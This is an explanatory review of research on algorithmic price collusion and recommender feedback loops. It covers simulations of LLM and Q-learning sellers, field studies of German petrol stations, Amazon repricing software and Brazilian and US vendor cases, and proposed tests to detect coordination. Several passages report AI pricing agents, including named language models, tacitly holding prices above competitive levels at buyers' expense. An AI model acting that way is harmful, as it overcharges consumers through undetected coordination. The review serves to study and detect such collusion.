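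Gemini earned the least of the three models that colluded. In the markets it shared with DeepSeek, Gemini charged 1.85 on average and DeepSeek charged 1.79. Under the demand formula, a Gemini seller earns 0.167 at those prices and a DeepSeek seller earns 0.197. Gemini seldom responded when undercut, so DeepSeek kept its advantage. Lee compares this to price leadership among human-run firms, in which the leader keeps the price up and loses customers to followers who charge slightly less.

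In the two-model markets, DeepSeek earned more than Claude, Claude more than Gemini, and all three more than GPT. Lee says the same order held with all four models together, but there Claude's index was higher than DeepSeek's, at 0.16 to 0.12. Gemini was still third, at 0.09.

GPT kept markets from settling. Prices settled in 11 of the 100 runs that included it and in 102 of the 120 that didn't. In most all-GPT runs, prices drifted to between 2.80 and 3.20. GPT's notes contained a rule for staying near its rivals' prices but no profit calculation, so the market followed whichever seller had moved last. Despite the negative index, buyers in all-GPT markets paid more on average than a monopolist would have charged.

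### Why the studies disagree

Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues (2026), in *Institutional AI*, also found that mixed pairs of models colluded about as much as same-model pairs. According to Lee, they tested GPT-5 Mini, Grok-4 Fast and Gemini 2.5 Flash in all three same-model pairs and all three mixed pairs, in a market where two sellers choose quantities.

Keppo, Li and colleagues (2026) reached nearly the opposite conclusion in *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion*. They used a 32-billion-parameter DeepSeek reasoning model in the standard two-seller market and ran each pairing ten times, for up to 1,000 rounds each. They told "patient" sellers to value future profit and "short-sighted" ones to consider only the current round.

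| Pair of sellers | Average price |
|---|---|
| Both patient | 1.80 |
| Both short-sighted | 1.47 (competitive) |
| One patient, one short-sighted | 1.62 |
| One can't see its rival's past prices | 1.58 |
| One 32-billion and one 14-billion-parameter model | 1.78 |
| Language model and frozen Q-learning program | 1.51 (lower of the two prices) |
| Language model and Q-learning program that keeps learning | 1.58 (lower of the two prices) |

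Much of the conflict arises because the studies varied different things. Lee changed the model but gave every seller the same instructions and information. Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues also changed the model. In Keppo and colleagues' table, the first large price drops appear when copies of one model have different aims or information. Changing the model's size hardly moved the price. Together, the studies suggest that sharing a model is neither necessary nor sufficient for high prices, and that sharing aims and information may matter more.

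A seller also adapted in one run where only it could see its rival's prices. The rival stayed at 1.60. The seller tried 1.65, got no response and eventually settled at 1.55, close to its best one-round reply of 1.53.

Keppo and colleagues also report that extra sellers break up collusion, but their percentages exaggerate the effect. Average prices were 2.00 with three sellers, 1.63 with four and 1.51 with five, which they describe as 36%, 11% and 3% above the competitive price. They measure all three against 1.47, the competitive price for two sellers. The three-seller average of 2.00 is exactly the monopoly price for three sellers. With four sellers the competitive price is 1.33, so 1.63 is about 23% above it, much the same as for two sellers. With five the competitive price is about 1.31, so 1.51 is about 15% above it.

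Where prices never settled, as with five sellers and in both Q-learning pairs, Keppo and colleagues report only the lowest price in the market, which makes the result look more competitive. A thousand rounds is also far too few for a Q-learning program to learn much about a new rival. The Q-learning pairs show that collusion doesn't appear quickly between very different systems, but it could still appear over a longer run.

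All these results come from fairly small or cheap models. Lee chose each provider's cheapest model, set reasoning to the minimum and used one short prompt. Each seller saw the last 20 rounds and could write itself a plan and a lesson, each up to 40 words. A stronger model with time to calculate might quickly abandon a price of 3.00. Even models from one provider can behave differently. Lee's GPT-5 nano sellers never settled, but Keppo and colleagues' main findings held when they switched to GPT-5 mini. Lee expects the ranking of models to change as providers replace them.

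### Markets of people and programs

A person and a Q-learning program have no common origin. Werner (2025), in *Algorithmic and Human Collusion*, put both into a market with 60 simulated buyers, who would each pay up to 4 and always bought from the cheapest seller. Sellers had no costs and chose whole-number prices from 0 to 5. Two sellers charging 4 earned 120 each, but if one dropped its price to 3, it would earn 180 that round. The main competitive benchmark was a price of 1. The programs learned a strategy beforehand and kept it fixed against people.

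With two sellers, markets with only programs were more collusive than any market that included a person. Prices in mixed pairs were similar to prices when both sellers were people. With three sellers, a single program made the market more competitive than one with only people. But when most of the three sellers were programs, prices could rise above those in all-human markets, especially if the people were inexperienced.

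A pair of programs therefore had an advantage that didn't carry over to a human partner. This fits the common-origin view, but it fits learned punishment just as well, because the programs had learned against other programs and people responded to them in many different ways. The most successful programs used "win-stay, lose-shift", a strategy that keeps a choice that has worked and changes one that hasn't. It works best with a partner whose responses suit it.

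### Telling likeness from adaptation

Researchers could apply Eschenbaum and colleagues' test to language models by stopping many runs of the same model at round 100 and exchanging sellers between runs, letting each keep its notes and price records. If prices were high because the sellers were alike, they should stay high after the exchange. If high prices depended on what particular sellers had learned about each other, they should fall at first and perhaps recover later. The researchers would need to swap sellers between runs with similar prices, since a mismatch in price levels could also disrupt pricing.

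A second experiment could remove the seller's influence on its rival. Half the sellers would face a live rival, and the other half a recording of a rival's prices from another run. The recording would look like an ordinary competitor but wouldn't react to the seller. Repeating this with same-model and different-model rivals would separate the effect of sharing a model from the effect of the rival's responses. Lee's Gemini sellers at 3.00 would probably keep that price against a recording. Calvano and colleagues' programs, if they could keep learning, should start to undercut the recording once they learned that it didn't retaliate.

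## Whether prices set by deployed software show it

Field evidence is scarce because real sellers rarely reveal which algorithm they run, whereas researchers know this in a simulation. When the CMA reviewed the subject in March 2026, it named only two studies of real prices, one of German petrol stations and one of Amazon sellers.

### German petrol stations

German petrol stations must report every price change to a public database within a minute. Assad, Clark and colleagues (2021) used these records in *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition* to follow 16,027 stations from January 2016 to December 2018. They calculated each station's margin by subtracting tax and the regional wholesale price from the pump price. The average margin was 8.3 cents per litre.

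The database doesn't show which stations use pricing software. A trade magazine had reported that machine-learning software became available to German stations in the summer of 2017, so the researchers looked for stations whose pricing habits changed abruptly. They tracked how often each station changed its price, how large the changes were and how quickly it reacted to a rival. For each measure, they used a statistical test to check every week as a possible turning point and picked the one with the clearest change. They counted a station as an adopter if the turning points for at least two measures fell within four weeks of each other.

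This method classified 3,323 stations as adopters, more than half of which changed in the spring or summer of 2017. Stations with a turning point in the number of price changes went from six changes a day to nine. Those with a turning point in reaction time went from 64 minutes to 54. The timing makes new software a plausible explanation, but a new manager or pricing policy could produce the same changes.

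Stations that adopted the software also tended to be in denser areas with more competition, and a simple comparison that ignored why stations adopted showed almost no effect on margins. Assad and colleagues therefore predicted each station's adoption from the share of its brand's other stations that had adopted. A brand may train staff or subsidise equipment, which makes its stations more likely to adopt regardless of local conditions. But if the brand changed its pricing policy at the same time, the estimated effect of the software would include the effect of the policy.

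By this method, adoption raised margins by 0.8 cents, or about 9%. The increase was 0.9 cents for stations with a rival in their postcode and 0.3 cents for those without one. Assad and colleagues conclude that the software affected competition and didn't merely improve forecasts of demand. This comparison is weak evidence because the 95% interval for stations without rivals, −0.7 to 1.3 cents, includes the 0.9-cent estimate for stations with them.

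Postcodes with exactly two stations provide a better test. The intervals in this table are calculated from the reported standard errors.

| Stations that adopted | Change in average margin (cents per litre) | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| One of the two | −0.8 | −2.4 to 0.8 |
| Both | 3.2 | 0.8 to 5.6 |
| Both, first six months | 0.6 | −0.2 to 1.4 |
| Both, months 7 to 12 | 1.2 | 0.0 to 2.4 |
| Both, after a year | 3.9 | 0.4 to 7.4 |

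When both stations adopted pricing software, margins rose by about 38%, with an interval of 10% to 66%. When only one adopted it, margins did not clearly change. An earlier draft by Assad put the increase for two adopters at 28%. The published version, *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition* (Assad, Clark and colleagues, 2024), extends the result to markets with three stations. Clark and Ershov (2023), in their own *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition*, summarise that version, which used four signs of adoption, including how a station's prices responded to oil prices and the weather. It found that margins rose by about 15% on average and by almost 40% in small markets where every station adopted. The estimates differed between drafts, but in all of them margins rose only where every local rival had adopted.

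The increase took about a year to become clear. Assad and colleagues think the software was slowly learning not to compete, as Calvano and colleagues' programs did. But a station that changes its price nine times a day makes about 3,300 changes a year, far fewer than the 400,000 or more rounds those programs needed. If the German software learned to collude, it must have trained beforehand or learned far more efficiently than those programs.

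The stations' behaviour fits deterrence better than the learning times do. After both stations in a postcode adopted pricing software, the chance that one answered the other's price cut within five minutes rose by 18 percentage points, with no such rise for price increases. The station that usually charged more had undercut its rival on about 10% of days before adoption, and almost never did so afterwards. Stations answered price cuts faster within the first six months, before margins had clearly risen, which is the expected order if they first had to learn that undercutting was no longer profitable. Some of the faster reaction may result from the method, which used reaction time as one of the signs of adoption, but that wouldn't explain why stations reacted faster only to cuts.

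The study's main weakness is that nobody outside the companies knows what software the stations used. Only about 100 postcodes had two adopters, and in some of those both may have bought from the same vendor. The trade magazine had named the Danish company a2i Systems as a supplier, and Harrington (2024) describes its software as widely adopted in Germany, but a2i told Assad and colleagues that it had never been active there. The company's published description of its software mentions a neural network that takes rivals' prices as an input, but no deliberate experimentation. Assad and colleagues consider this closer to passive learning than to Q-learning. A passive learner that only maximises its current profit can't sustain high prices through threats.

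### High prices from a fixed rule

The German market also had a pricing rule that involved no learning. In 2015, Shell promised its loyalty-card holders that each of its stations would match the lowest price among the ten nearest stations within 30 minutes. Assad and colleagues cite two studies that found a very quick rise in average petrol prices afterwards. They also checked that their own results weren't due to Shell stations and their neighbours.

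A rule that matches a rival's price can raise prices because the rival can no longer expect to win many customers by cutting its own. Suppose sellers A and B have no costs and each faces demand of 2.5 − *p* + 0.6*q*, where *p* is its own price and *q* is the other's. A sets its price each morning, and seconds later B's software sets B's price by a fixed rule that A knows about.

If B matches A's price, then *q* equals *p* and A's demand becomes 2.5 − 0.4*p*. A now loses far fewer customers when it raises its price. Its best price is 2.5/0.8, or 3.13, which is the price a monopolist would choose.

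| B's rule | A's price | B's price | A's revenue | B's revenue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No rule (both set prices at once) | 1.79 | 1.79 | 3.19 | 3.19 |
| Best one-round reply to A | 1.98 | 1.84 | 3.22 | 3.40 |
| Always 5% below A | 2.91 | 2.76 | 3.63 | 4.09 |
| Match A | 3.13 | 3.13 | 3.91 | 3.91 |

Even a rule that always undercuts A raises both prices by more than half. In the second row, B always charges the price that earns it most in the current round, so it isn't threatening A. Wu and Zeevi's oblivious seller and its perfectly informed rival ended at the same two prices as A and B, but that seller had misjudged its customers, whereas A makes no mistake. An observer who saw only the prices couldn't tell the two cases apart.

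Zach Brown and Alexander MacKay developed the theory behind this example. An early draft of their paper, *Competition in Pricing Algorithms* (Brown and MacKay, 2019), shows that even simple linear rules can lead to prices above the usual competitive level, and uses hourly prices of over-the-counter medicines from five large online retailers. In a later draft, also using hourly data from five retailers, Brown and MacKay (2021) found that the retailers changed prices at regular intervals, some more often than others. The faster ones seemed to use rules based on their rivals' prices.

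The published version, *Competition in Pricing Algorithms* (Brown and MacKay, 2023), adds that such rules can widen the gaps between sellers' prices and make mergers more harmful to buyers. The main weakness is that the link from rules to higher prices comes from the model. The retailers' data show differences in pricing speed and apparent responses to rivals, but not what the same retailers would have charged without the software.

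Even customers of the same software company can reprice at different speeds. In a letter to the CMA, MacKay and Brown cite a repricing service that offers to respond to competitors within 90 seconds for $249 a month, or hourly for $79. MacKay (2022), in *Dynamic Pricing Algorithms, Consumer Harm, and Regulatory Response*, argues that the resulting high prices are a harm distinct from collusion and can arise in a competitive market.

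Assad and colleagues tested whether unequal technology could explain the German results. If it did, margins should have risen when only one of two stations adopted the software, but the other station's margins did not change significantly. This is fairly good evidence against an explanation based on unequal speed, but it doesn't rule out fixed rules at both stations. The slow rise in margins is evidence against fixed rules, because a fixed rule could affect prices within days, as Shell's promise apparently did. Even so, managers might take months to understand how a rival's rule works and stop cutting prices.

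### Repricing on Amazon and Bol.com

The best field evidence on fixed rules comes from Amazon. *Algorithmic Pricing, Price Wars, and Tacit Collusion*, by the economist Leon Musolff, uses records from a company that sells repricing software to Amazon sellers. The records show when a seller first switched the software on, to within a few days. The rules are also known, since sellers pick them from a menu. A typical rule undercuts the cheapest competitor by a set amount until the price reaches a minimum the seller chose.

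At first, the software made the market more competitive. Musolff's estimates imply that sellers' prices fell by about 7% on the day they switched it on and by about 15% after 60 days. The price in the Buy Box, the offer that Amazon displays most prominently, was about 9% lower by then. A seller's share of time in the Buy Box rose by nine percentage points, from an average of 26%.

Software companies then developed a "resetting" rule. It also undercuts competitors, but once the price reaches the minimum, it raises the price again, which is meant to get competitors to follow. Musolff found that in markets with fewer than six serious competitors, a seller's switch to resetting eventually raised both the market price and competitors' prices by 11.4%.

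Musolff's model explains why an undercutting rule raises its price after a resetting rule does. Suppose two sellers have no costs and buyers purchase 20 − *p* units at price *p* from the cheaper seller, so the monopoly price is 10. If both sellers always undercut, the price falls to zero. If one resets, the undercutter also raises its price, to just below its rival's. When each cut is 1, Musolff's formulas imply that the resetter should let the price fall to about 6 and then raise it to about 14. The average price on the way down is 10, the same as under monopoly.

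The resetter earns about 42 per period this way. It could instead try to win every sale, but if the undercutter would cut its price as low as 2, the resetter would have to charge less than 2 and would earn less than 36.

In this model, two resetters would also compete the price down to cost. High prices therefore depend on the sellers using different rules, which is the opposite of what the common-origin view suggests. The cycle breaks down with several undercutters, because they keep undercutting each other and ignore the seller that has raised its price. This may be why the measured effect came from markets with few serious competitors.

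Such cycles were still rare. Under Musolff's strict definition, which required at least four cycles in a row with at least seven steps each, exactly one offer on a product was cycling 1.5% of the time. When at least one offer was cycling, there was a 35% chance that two were, far higher than if sellers had cycled independently.

The main weakness is that sellers chose when to switch on the software and which rule to use, so other changes in their businesses could have affected prices. The price decline was also smaller for the 4,035 offers with sales and cost records than for the rest, and it was not statistically significant. Musolff warns that the sellers behind these offers aren't typical.

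Even so, the study is good evidence that sellers' programs can coordinate without messages or learning. Instead, the people who designed and chose the rules learned that undercutting led to price wars and replaced it with something more profitable.

Evidence from Bol.com, the largest online marketplace in the Netherlands and Belgium, is harder to interpret. In *Algorithms in the Marketplace*, Wieting and Sapi (joined by Philip Hanspach for the version published in 2024) analysed about 2,800 popular products over a little more than two months. Wieting and Sapi found that sellers using algorithms sometimes raised the Buy Box price and sometimes lowered it. These sellers also benefited from each other's presence, which Wieting and Sapi consider consistent with collusion.

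But the study couldn't observe how the sellers' algorithms worked. In *Pricing Algorithms Out of the Box*, Calzolari and Hanspach (2025) reviewed the pricing software on sale and found everything from basic fixed rules to self-learning AI. Two sellers that benefit from each other's software could therefore both be using learning algorithms, or they could be an undercutter and a resetter like those on Amazon. Sellers may also be more likely to use algorithms for products that already have high margins, and two months is a short time to separate that from the effect of the software.

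Coordination needn't raise prices. Zhao and Berman (2025), in *Algorithmic Collusion of Pricing and Advertising on E-commerce Platforms*, combine simulated learners with data from Amazon. When searching takes shoppers a lot of effort, learners that choose both prices and advertising bids can coordinate in a way that lowers prices. Sellers that bid less against each other for advertising spend less, and can pass some of the saving on to shoppers. A study that tests only for high prices would miss this kind of coordination.

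### When a vendor connects the sellers

In Brazil, the connection between petrol stations was partly visible. The startup Aprix collected stations' public prices from across the country, combined them with each client's private costs and sales, and recommended a daily price, which the station's manager had to approve. Oliveira Neto (2026) reports in *Premium, Regular, or Collusive* that a sales brochure explained the prisoner's dilemma to prospective clients, and that Aprix's webinars urged them to resist lowering prices. Stations could have stopped competing because of that advice, whatever the algorithm recommended.

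Economists at CADE, Brazil's competition authority, compared Aprix's clients with other stations in the same municipalities, using weekly prices from 2015 to 2022. Petrol prices at client stations rose by 0.5 to 0.8% relative to the others. The German effect looks much larger because it is a percentage of the margin, not of the price. As a percentage of the price, average adoption in Germany raised pump prices by about 0.4%, or 0.6 cents on 1.36 euros.

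The Brazilian estimate could easily be too low. CADE's economists didn't know when each client had joined, so they used early 2020, when Aprix was growing quickly, as the joining date for every client. The comparison stations also competed with the clients, so if they raised their prices because the clients had, the comparison would miss that part of the effect. But the economists warned that factors besides the software could have raised clients' prices.

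CADE settled the case in April 2026 without a finding of collusion. Aprix didn't have to redesign the algorithm, but it agreed to keep clients' pricing and strategy data separate and not to require clients to follow its recommendations. It must also notify CADE whenever its clients reach 20% of a municipal market.

US rental software presents the same difficulty. The economists Sophie Calder-Wang and Gi Heung Kim have studied its effect on rents, but higher rents among users of one program can't show that separate systems learned to coordinate, because landlords' private data could have linked their prices directly. The US Department of Justice focused on those data in the settlement it proposed with RealPage in November 2025. According to Morrison Foerster's *(Still) All About Algorithms*, the settlement would stop RealPage from using competitors' non-public data to determine rents and require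 changes to features that favour price increases over decreases.

Buying software from the same vendor doesn't by itself amount to an agreement between the customers. In *Gibson v. Cendyn*, guests of Las Vegas casino hotels alleged that the hotels had used the same software to inflate room prices. In August 2025, the federal appeals court for the Ninth Circuit upheld the dismissal. It reasoned that each hotel could decide independently to buy the product, even if it knew that competitors had done so. The licence didn't require hotels to accept the recommended prices, and the plaintiffs didn't allege that the software used one hotel's confidential data to advise another. The ruling is about what counts as an agreement and doesn't settle whether the software raised prices.

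Harrington proposes an economic test of whether firms in such cases adopted the software jointly or independently, based on how adopters' prices vary with the number of adopters. A pending Brazilian case is more relevant to the problem of separate systems. In April 2026, CADE opened formal proceedings over identical or nearly identical fares charged by the airlines GOL and LATAM on overlapping routes. No common software vendor is central to the case, and both airlines say they set fares independently. Similar costs and demand could produce similar fares, so investigators will need to find out how each airline's system responds to the other's prices.

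### Data that would settle the matter

The Amazon study had fairly exact adoption dates and known rules, but the programs it covered didn't learn. The German stations may have used software that did, though the researchers had to guess both what the software was and when it was adopted. Assad, Clark and colleagues (2022) acknowledge in *Identifying Algorithmic Pricing Technology Adoption in Retail Gasoline Markets* that information about firms' pricing technology is rarely available.

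To show that deployed learners coordinate, researchers would need a record of which program each seller used, what data it received, when it began to control prices and when its owner overrode it. The rival sellers would also have to use separate vendors, or at least separate copies of the software that share no private data.

The best evidence would come from a random roll-out. Two petrol brands could let researchers choose at random which local markets got the learning software first. Neither station would have it in some markets, only one would in others, and both would in a third group. In a fourth group, stations would use a fixed rule that changed prices as often as the learning software did. If margins rose equally under the fixed rule and the learning software, speed or automatic responses would be enough to explain the increase. If margins rose only where both stations used the learning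 software, learning would be a much more likely cause.

Where random assignment isn't possible, a staggered roll-out could help, provided the companies set the schedule in advance and didn't base it on local margins. Researchers could then compare stations that had switched with similar ones that hadn't yet, while both faced the same changes in fuel costs and national demand.

Either kind of trial would need to be long and fairly large. The German increase became clear only after a year, so a six-month trial might miss it. With about 100 two-adopter markets, the German estimate ranged from 0.8 to 5.6 cents. Halving the width of that range with the same method would take about 400 such markets, although random assignment should make each market more informative.

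## Whether recommenders that share an audience show it

Recommenders are programs that choose which products, songs or videos to show each person. Even without setting prices, recommenders on separate platforms can affect each other because many people use more than one. If a video app gets someone interested in baking, that person may start looking at cake tins on a shopping site, and the site's recommender will learn from those clicks.

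A recommender can change both the data it later trains on and the data that another company's system trains on. Only influence on another system counts as coupling. Researchers have studied recommenders' influence on their own data much more, and that work helps to show how much recommendations can influence an audience.

### How a recommender changes its own data

*Bias and Debias in Recommender System* (Chen, Dong and colleagues, 2020) divides the loop into three stages: people's choices produce data, a model learns from the data, and the model's recommendations influence what people choose next.

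Suppose a music service has two new songs that listeners would like equally. By chance, song A has 12 plays and song B has 10. The recommender ranks songs by plays, and the home page has room for only one, so it shows A to the next 1,000 visitors. If 10% of them play it, A has 112 plays and B still has 10. When the recommender retrains, A appears to be about eleven times as popular as B. Nobody can tell from the log how many people would have played B if the recommender had shown it.

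A missing click is ambiguous, since the person may dislike the item or may never have seen it. Ratings have a related problem, because people choose what to rate. Chen and colleagues describe a survey that asked people to rate randomly selected items and compared the answers with ratings people had given by choice. When people chose what to rate, they mostly rated things they liked, and were also more likely to rate things that were especially good or bad.

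*How Algorithmic Confounding in Recommendation Systems Increases Homogeneity and Decreases Utility* (Chaney, Stewart and Engelhardt, 2018) is an influential early simulation of recommenders that train on choices shaped by their own earlier recommendations. *T-RECS* (2021), which presents a tool for simulating recommenders, describes the set-up. In each round, every user sees a list of items that the model predicts they will like. The user has only a rough idea of how much they would enjoy each item, pays more attention to some positions in the list than others, and picks one item.

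The feedback loop made users' behaviour more alike than it would have been if everyone had received the recommendations that best matched their tastes, and users did not enjoy their choices more. The *T-RECS* version compares recommenders that train once with recommenders that retrain repeatedly, to distinguish narrowing caused by feedback from narrowness that was there from the start.

### Two simulated years of shopping and listening

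*A Simulation Framework for Studying Systemic Effects of Feedback Loops* (Barlacchi, Lalli and colleagues, 2025) used a more realistic simulation based on the purchase histories of 2,191 Amazon customers. On each simulated day, the same customers shopped and bought the same number of items as in the real records, but the simulation determined what they bought from 1,561 product categories.

The adoption rate is the probability that a purchase comes from the recommender's list of 20 suggestions. For other purchases, the customer picks from a set in which 40% of the products are popular with everyone, 40% are ones the customer has often bought before, and 20% are unfamiliar. The researchers tried adoption rates from 0 to 1 and retrained each recommender every month for two years.

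They measured concentration with the Gini coefficient. A customer's coefficient is 0 if they buy all their products equally often, and it approaches 1 as their purchases concentrate on a few products. The collective coefficient measures the same thing for everyone's purchases combined.

Moving from no adoption to full adoption lowered the average customer's coefficient by 11% to 35%, depending on the recommender. Each person's purchases became more even, yet with most recommenders the population's purchases became more concentrated. To see how both can happen, suppose three customers each buy a different favourite product three times and batteries once. If all three switch to buying coffee twice and vitamins twice, each person's purchases become more even, but the group buys two products instead of four.

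Whether the feedback loop made customers' purchases more alike depended heavily on the recommender's design. At full adoption, a system called LightGCN suggested only the 20 most popular products, and the average overlap between customers' purchases rose by as much as 110%. With NeuMF, the most accurate system, the overlap fell by up to 33%.

In *The Diversity Paradox Revisited*, Barlacchi, Lalli and colleagues (2026) extended the simulation to music, using Last.fm listening records for 366 people and 9,254 artists. They also repeated the shopping simulation with a different selection of customers and recommenders. Adoption had a much smaller effect on collective concentration in music than in shopping, where the collective coefficient rose from 0.71 to 0.95 with the SpectralCF recommender.

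Three of the eight recommenders concentrated purchases especially strongly. In tests before the simulations began, those three had suggested only 2%, 4% and 7% of the available products, and the other five between 39% and 71%. Much of the concentration may therefore have come from recommendations that were narrow from the start. The simulations can't show whether it did, because every recommender retrained each month. Adding versions that trained only once would show how much the retraining loop contributed.

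### Why a single snapshot can mislead

When Barlacchi and colleagues followed simulated people from month to month over two years, individual diversity fell at every adoption rate. Higher adoption gave people a more diverse starting point but did not stop the decline. At the end of the two years, people who had followed more recommendations had more even listening histories and, with most recommenders, slightly more even shopping histories, but these differences do not show that recommendations gradually broadened their tastes.

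They conclude that the apparent gain in individual diversity is illusory. That is too strong, because the adoption rates they simulated include zero. If diversity falls even when nobody follows a recommendation, the recommender can't be responsible for the whole decline. Comparing adoption rates is the better guide to the recommender's effect, since it shows what similar people would have chosen with less influence from it. Such a comparison at a single point in time is misleading only if someone reads it as a forecast of how tastes will change.

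Some of the decline may come from the simulation itself. Customers who ignore the recommender often choose from their own past purchases, which makes them repetitive. The Gini coefficient also tends to rise as a purchase history gets longer. Someone who buys coffee every month and three other products each January has bought everything once by the end of January, and scores 0. By September the score is 0.5, although the person's habits haven't changed.

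The coefficient also excludes products a person has never bought, so someone who buys two products equally often scores the same as someone who buys fifty equally often. This matters for the Last.fm results, where the most popular artists gained almost no new listeners with SpectralCF. Barlacchi and colleagues attribute the more even listening histories to people dividing their time differently among artists they already knew.

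The rise in collective concentration among Amazon shoppers is more convincing, because it appeared both over time and as adoption increased. It also agrees with a field experiment at an online retailer (Lee and Hosanagar, 2018), in which recommendations raised individual diversity but reduced collective diversity. The experiment supports the claim that recommendations shift demand, but it does not show that the shift reached another company's system.

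### Competing for users and their data

*Competing AI* (Ginart, Zhang and Kwon, 2021) studies several systems that compete for users. Each system starts with a small random sample of data. In every round, a new user arrives, each system makes a prediction for that user, and the user picks one system. Only the chosen system receives the correct answer and adds it to its training data.

Users tend to favour systems that are right, perhaps because of past experience. A user is e^α times as likely to choose any given correct system as any given incorrect one, where α measures how well informed users are. They choose at random when α is 0, and when α is 2, a user facing one correct system and three incorrect ones chooses the correct one 71% of the time.

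Small differences between the systems can then grow. Suppose music service A is right about jazz fans 60% of the time and service B 40% of the time, and their errors are independent. With α at 2, A attracts 58% of jazz fans. If data from those fans raise A's accuracy to 90% while B's stays at 40%, A's share rises to 69%. B now receives less data about jazz and has no record of the listeners it lost. The reverse may happen with folk fans.

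Systems A and B are coupled because A's improvement changes what B learns, though neither needs to observe or respond to the other. In one experiment, four neural networks competed to recognise five hand gestures. When users were well informed, three of the networks specialised in one gesture each and the fourth in two. In another experiment, eight systems predicted people's incomes, and one came to specialise in men and another in women.

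Specialisation made the systems worse at serving the general population. To check that narrow samples were responsible, Ginart and colleagues ran a comparison in which the winning system received data from a random user instead of the one who had chosen it. The systems received the same amount of data but were more accurate across the whole population. For linear regression, they also prove that when *k* systems compete and users choose perfectly, competition can raise the average error to at least 2k/(k + 1) times that of a single system, which is 1.33 times for two systems and 1.6 times for four. This result describes unfavourable data, so the penalty may be smaller in practice.

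Users may still benefit, because they can choose the specialist that suits them. But if the number of users is fixed, adding systems leaves each system with less data. In an example from Ginart and colleagues, one system with all the data is right 90% of the time, two systems that divide the data are each right 85%, and a system with only its initial data is right 55%. The table shows the share of users who receive a correct prediction at these accuracies, assuming that the systems' errors are independent.

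| How well informed users are (α) | One system | Two systems | Very many systems |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (choose at random) | 90% | 85% | 55% |
| 1.5 | 90% | 93% | 85% |
| 4 | 90% | 97% | 99% |

In the middle row, quality is higher with two systems than with one or very many. Two systems give users a useful choice and still have enough data to learn from. With very many, each system is right only 55% of the time, and users don't know enough to avoid all the wrong ones. In one of the gesture experiments, quality peaked at 16 systems.

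Ginart and colleagues simulated competing recommenders over 200,000 rounds. Users returned repeatedly and chose between recommenders based on how good each one's past suggestions had been. Competition again made each recommender worse for the general population, and users again did best with an intermediate number of recommenders.

The result resembles an agreement to divide up a market, although there was no agreement. It probably exaggerates how much established platforms would specialise. In the gesture and income experiments, each system started with only three examples, so the initial chance differences were large. All the systems also used the same learning method, whereas real platforms may differ from the start or buy the data they lack.

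### When several systems change one audience

In Ginart and colleagues' experiments, the systems affect which users each one sees, but the users' tastes stay the same. The theory of multiplayer performative prediction also covers cases where the systems change the population itself. As before, system *i* has a model θᵢ and receives data from a distribution Dᵢ that depends on every system's model. Narang and colleagues call a set of models performatively stable when each model is the best fit to the data that the whole set produces. If each system's error depends directly only on its own model and data, this means that

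θᵢ* minimises the average of ℓᵢ(θᵢ, z), where z comes from Dᵢ(θ₁*, …, θₙ*)

Here ℓᵢ is system i's prediction error. Retraining at such a point gives each system the model it already had. A Nash equilibrium is more demanding, because each system must also account for how changing its own model would change the data.

Suppose two video apps share an audience. App A forecasts that people will watch *x* minutes of cooking videos on it each evening and fills its feed accordingly. App B does the same with a forecast of *y*. The minutes people actually watch are, on average,

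on A: 10 + 0.6x + by

on B: 10 + 0.6y + bx

The 0.6 is each app's effect on its own data, and *b* is its effect on the other app's data. *b* is positive if cooking videos on one app make people want more of them everywhere, and negative if people have had enough of them by the time they open the other app. After each month, each app sets its forecast to the average it has just observed.

The apps in the table start with nearly the same forecasts, 11 minutes for A and 9 for B.

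| Effect on the other app (b) | A and B after one month | After five months | Eventually |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 18.4 and 17.6 | 36.9 and 36.9 | 50 and 50 |
| 0 (no coupling) | 16.6 and 15.4 | 23.9 and 23.8 | 25 and 25 |
| −0.6 | 11.2 and 8.8 | 12.5 and 7.5 | 25 and 0 |

When the effect is positive, the apps become identical, and each ends up with twice as much cooking as it would have without coupling. Both forecasts are then correct on average, so neither model needs correcting. The outcome can be stable in this sense without being good for viewers.

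With the negative effect, the apps diverge. They would stay at 10 minutes each if they started exactly there, but even a small difference grows by 20% a month until B stops showing cooking videos. A becomes the cooking app because its first forecast happened to be two minutes higher.

Narang and colleagues prove that repeated retraining reaches a single stable point if the data don't respond too strongly to the models. In this example, their condition is that √(2 × (0.6² + b²)) must be below 1. The value is 0.89 in the top row and 0.85 in the middle row, but 1.20 in the bottom row, where the apps move apart, so the guarantee doesn't cover that case.

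A stable point may not exist if the audience reacts abruptly. Farina and Perdomo repeat an example from earlier work in which the outcome is 0 whenever the forecast is above 0.5, and 1 otherwise. A song could behave like this if a high forecast led the app to play it so often that everyone got tired of it. An app that retrains only on the latest data will switch between forecasts of 0 and 1 forever. If it retrains on its whole history, its forecast stays near 0.5, which is about as good as any fixed forecast could be. The amount of old data an app keeps can therefore determine whether the loop settles down.

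### A recommender and the sellers it ranks

A platform's recommender can also influence its sellers' pricing programs. In the standard pricing market, buyers see every product. Xu, Lee and Tan (2023), in *Algorithmic Collusion or Competition*, simulated three Q-learning sellers on a platform that shows each shopper only two of their products. They based the shoppers on Expedia data from one destination, where some visitors had seen hotels in random order. This let them separate visitors' preferences from the effect of Expedia's usual ranking.

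The researchers compared three platforms: one that chose products to maximise total revenue, one that maximised shoppers' utility (the value of the purchase to the shopper, minus the effort of searching), and one that chose at random. Each simulation ran 50 times for three million rounds.

| How the platform chooses products | Average price | Average seller revenue | Shopper utility |
|---|---|---|---|
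| To maximise revenue | 2.38 | 0.258 | 0.375 |
| At random | 1.66 | 0.216 | 0.477 |
| To maximise utility | 0.91 | 0.117 | 0.651 |

The revenue-maximising recommender pushed prices close to the highest the sellers could charge, 2.59. Xu and colleagues explain that the recommender makes undercutting unprofitable. When all three sellers charge the same high price, the platform shows each equally often. If one cuts its price, showing its product brings in less revenue, so the platform shows the other two more, and the program of the seller that cut its price learns to raise it again.

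The platform's display rule can punish price cuts here, as the rival seller's program did in Calvano and colleagues' experiment. Xu and colleagues found much the same results with simpler sellers that didn't look ahead. High prices in a market like this would therefore be weak evidence that the sellers' programs had learned to punish each other's price cuts.

The utility-maximising recommender had the opposite effect and also made the sellers less alike. Two of them tended to charge somewhat more and sell less, while the third charged less and sold more, and all three earned similar revenue. If one of the expensive sellers cut its price, the recommender would hardly show the other expensive one, which would then cut its price too, leaving all three worse off.

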